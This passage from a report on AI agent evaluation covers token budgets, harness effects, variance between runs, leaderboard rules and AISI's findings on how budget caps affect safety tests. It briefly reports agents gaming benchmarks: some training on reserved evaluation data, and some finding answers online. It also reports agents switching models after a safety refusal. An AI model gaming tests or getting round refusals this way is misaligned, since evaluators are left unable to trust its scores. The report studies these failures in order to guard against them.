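Dividing total tokens by the number of agents can make a large team appear to use little compute. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the most efficient size, but total tokens kept rising as the teams grew. If one agent uses 15,000 tokens and a team of eight uses 10,000 each, the team uses fewer tokens per agent but more than five times as many in total. Tokens per agent also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

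### Differences between harnesses and between runs

A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by building the prompts, providing the tools and ending the run. Two single agents built on the same model can differ a lot because of their harnesses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, cite an experiment by Lewis that changed only how a harness managed its context. With a tight context limit, the number of software tasks the agent solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. If a multi-agent system and its baseline use different harnesses, a difference caused by the harnesses can look like an effect of coordination.

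Results also vary between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose work Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarize, ran six agent configurations ten times each at two temperatures on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's pass@1 could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

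Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied repeated runs of a single task, in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. In the largest part of the study, each of three agents ran 52 times with each of two models.

The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. When they compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the one with the lower true average (as estimated from all its runs) came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. If runs have standard deviation s and the true difference is d, the number needed for each system is roughly

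$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

The largest difference between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, about half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference that size would take about 66 runs of each agent, for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

The best harness can also depend on the model. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.0152 in the pi harness, but by only 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. Pi had the lowest average score of the three with the smaller model and the highest with the larger one. The pattern was less clear when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from a later year, so it may be partly specific to the original data.

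The choice of harness can affect cost even more than it affects accuracy. At list prices, one job cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code with the same model and provider. Most of the gap came from how much of the input the provider served from its cache, so costs can differ widely even when two harnesses send similar amounts of text.

Repeated sampling worked well on this task because each attempt started from a fresh copy of the files and the agents had a labeled dataset for comparing programs. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the average gain of 0.0091 from the larger model. Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136.

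These gains required checking the programs for rule violations before choosing one. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the whole batch of flights they were predicting. Choosing by score alone would therefore often have selected a program that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend letting agents see only the evaluation score, not the labels, and testing whether the prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch do.

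## The budgets behind leaderboard scores and safety tests

Leaderboards put scores from many models and agents side by side, but the systems they rank may have had very different budgets.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to test agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. SWE-bench ranks systems by the share of real software bugs they fix. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests models on the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, explains the rules for two of its rankings in *Coding Agent Index Methodology* and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The rules differ in several ways:

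| Leaderboard | Attempts behind a score | Cost | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Complete agent runs | Dollars and tokens, plotted against accuracy | A model in a named harness |
| SWE-bench Verified, all systems | One fix per bug, possibly after several runs | Not part of the main result | A whole system of any design |
| SWE-bench Verified, bash-only | One run of a simple agent per bug | Not part of the main result | A model in a fixed harness |
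| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | One run of the benchmark | Dollars per task | A model without tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 | One run of the benchmark | Dollars per task | A model in one of two labelled harnesses |
| Coding Agent Index | Average of three attempts per task | Dollars, tokens by type and time per task | An agent with particular settings |
| Intelligence Index | Average of one to five attempts per task | Dollars, output tokens and time per task | A model in the tester's own setup |

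SWE-bench's full leaderboard includes both simple agents and systems that make several attempts and review them. The bash-only view is better for comparing models because they all use the same agent, mini-SWE-agent. However, the agent's developers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 sets the temperature to 0 where possible and reads commands from the model's text, while version 2 doesn't set the temperature and uses tool calls.

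Testers don't always use the same number of tasks either. SWE-bench Verified has 500, but the research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. If a model solves 350 of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, it scores 73.4% on the smaller set and 70.0% on the full one. Epoch AI expects its own exclusions to have a negligible effect.

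On the Coding Agent Index, an attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs out of time or stops at a safety refusal. If the provider blocked the request, however, Artificial Analysis first reruns the attempt up to ten times. Some agents respond to a refusal by switching to another model, and the finished attempt counts like any other, so a score can include a second model's work. The published cost assumes the model's typical rate of cached input instead of the rate during the run, which makes it more useful to buyers but less accurate as a record of what the test used.

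### What HAL found about cost and effort

HAL's software records every API call, along with tokens and cost, for any agent. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They calculated costs using token prices from September 24, 2025.

In HAL's tests on nine benchmarks, the most expensive model run on a benchmark was on the cost-accuracy frontier only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it seven times. On average, fewer than a third of the models reached it. The cheap models' success partly reflects how HAL draws the frontier. It starts from zero cost and zero accuracy, since a buyer can always choose to use no agent, so a very cheap model can be on it with a low score.

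Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks where it ran, but on the dollar frontier in only one. Prices can also change quickly. For example, OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% since its release. HAL's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* therefore lets readers enter new token prices and see the updated costs.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, we would expect at least 18 of the 36 to be equal or lower. The result is good evidence that more reasoning does not reliably help, but weak evidence that it hurts. The high setting for the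 Claude models was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about much larger budgets.

On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two points. The paper attributes the ninefold gap in cost to the harness, but the model changed too. Comparisons that use the same model are more informative. On two benchmarks, harnesses built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 such comparisons. Across those two benchmarks and a third, the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper.

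Some failures had little to do with the models. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some successes were also suspect. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online, and the researchers discarded all results from one customer-service harness after discovering that its built-in examples came from the test itself.

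### One model at two budgets

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, with two budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task, semi-private set | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task, semi-private set | $26 | $4,560 |
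| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens under both budgets, so the larger budget allowed more samples, not longer ones. On the semi-private set, each additional task solved with the larger budget cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. The report doesn't explain how the system chose a final answer from its samples, so another researcher couldn't build a matching baseline from these figures alone.

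The same run has also had three prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost of the smaller budget on the public set as $6,677, or about $17 per task. ARC Prize later switched to the prices of o1-pro, a more expensive model, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the two budgets at $200 and $20,000 per semi-private task. In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated the costs at $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table. It seems to have missed the smaller budget on the public set, which is still listed at $66,772, ten times the original cost. Readers can find and correct this mistake from the token count, since 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at the new price.

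ARC-AGI-1 was already close to saturation in 2024, and ARC Prize has since released two successors. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra has reached 99.9%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider's harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores and total costs, with the costs rounded to the nearest $100:

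| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

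With both harnesses, the highest effort setting was the cheapest. A model that works out a game early probably needs fewer turns, which can save more tokens than the extra reasoning uses. An effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a measured budget. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, and all 12 of these runs cost more.

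The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The provider's harness alone raised Astra's best score by 37 points. Both of Astra's scores are useful, but only its score in the standard harness can be fairly compared with other models' scores in that harness.

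### Why safety tests need larger budgets

Comparisons at equal budgets test whether an agent's design adds anything. Safety testers need to find out what someone could accomplish with the model, whether success comes from the design or from extra computation. They need to use a good harness and allow the budget that a determined user would spend, because a low cap can make a model look safer than it is. If the user needs to succeed only once and can recognize success, pass@k is the relevant measure.

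The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the cap matters. The table combines results from AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) with results from AISI's tests on simulated computer networks. "Task length" is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

| Test | Token budgets compared | Effect of the larger budget | Still rising at the limit? |
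|---|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks, leading models | 2.5 million and 50 million | Task length rose from about 2 to 14 hours | Yes, for the latest models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 1 million and 10 million | Scores rose by about 25% | Yes, on Terminal-Bench |
| Simulated networks | 10 million and 100 million | Gains of up to 59% | Yes |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Up to the usual budget | Scores levelled off | No |

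The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though the direction of the effect is much clearer. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours long, so the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested, unless it has since added longer ones.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task takes a person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The pattern held even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. On one simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests rebuilding existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could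 not.

Larger budgets need not be expensive. In another set of tests, AISI set a limit of 50 million tokens, and runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Success rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost more than the last. Even so, a cap of a few million tokens can miss capabilities that an ordinary user could afford.

Even so, AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap to track progress. In May, it wrote that without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it could not estimate their task lengths. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. The capped figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but AISI acknowledges that they understate what the models can do.

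The cap also affects the apparent rate of progress, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a task-length doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also finds that fixed budgets increasingly understate the newest models, in tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, so that readers can see how performance changes with budget.

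A LessWrong analysis of data from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found a much smaller effect from a different kind of cap. Even with an agent's spending capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost for the same task, the task length that models could handle still doubled about every three months. The two findings are compatible because a cap based on human cost allows ten times as much for a ten-hour task as for a one-hour task, whereas AISI's fixed cap allows the same for both.

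Scores do not keep rising for every agent. Ord points out that in METR's chart for GPT-5, published in 2025, the agents' task lengths eventually levelled off as spending increased, while people could keep doing longer tasks for more pay. If a score levels off, a tester can simply report its highest level. METR (2026) notes that this is a common solution but that it doesn't work if the score never levels off. Another option is to fix a target score and report the lowest spending that reaches it. If s(x) is the score with spending x, the measure is

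$$x^*=\inf\{x : s(x)\ge \bar{s}\}$$

where s̄ is the target. For example, if an agent scores 40% with $1 per task, 55% with $5 and 60% with $20, and these are the only budgets tested, its cost for a target of 50% is $5. The measure has no finite value if the agent never reaches the target, so a safety tester would still need to report how far the tests went.

AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation stops extending the range of tasks a model can solve. It expects extra computation to help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming and mathematics. Scores on HealthBench levelled off early, so testers may need very large budgets only for some kinds of task.

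### What a score report needs

Researchers can match a published result only if the report describes both the system and what it used. This is an example for an invented agent whose token use and prices match those of the 20-turn Claude Opus 5.5 agent described earlier:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort, with the harness and its version named |
| Tasks | 200, with none excluded |
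| Attempts | One complete agent run per task |
| Selection rule | The agent submits its last program; it can run the public tests but cannot see the grading tests |
| Tokens per task | 11,500 new input, 123,500 cached input, 4,000 output including reasoning |
| Cost per task | $0.16, at list prices on December 1, 2026 |
| Cap | 40 turns per run; 24 runs (12%) reached it and failed |
| Technical failures | Six runs restarted once after API errors; two failed again and count as wrong; token totals include all restarts |
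| Result | 140 tasks solved (70%) |

The separate token counts let another researcher match the agent's budget in completion tokens, total tokens or money. They also keep the report useful when prices change. If the price of cached input doubled, for example, the agent's cost would rise from 16.2 to 18.7 cents per task. The report should also mention any parallel attempts that a provider's model makes within a single request.

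The share of runs that reached the cap shows how much a larger budget could change the result. In the example, a higher cap could raise the score from 70% to at most 82%, provided the agent otherwise behaved the same way. If only two runs had reached the cap, the limit would hardly matter for a single attempt, though restarting the agent on failed tasks might still help. A safety test report should therefore give scores at several budgets, including one with repeated attempts.

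If experimenters run each task several times, they should publish the number of successes on each task as well as the average. Readers can then estimate pass@k and pass^k, and see whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time.
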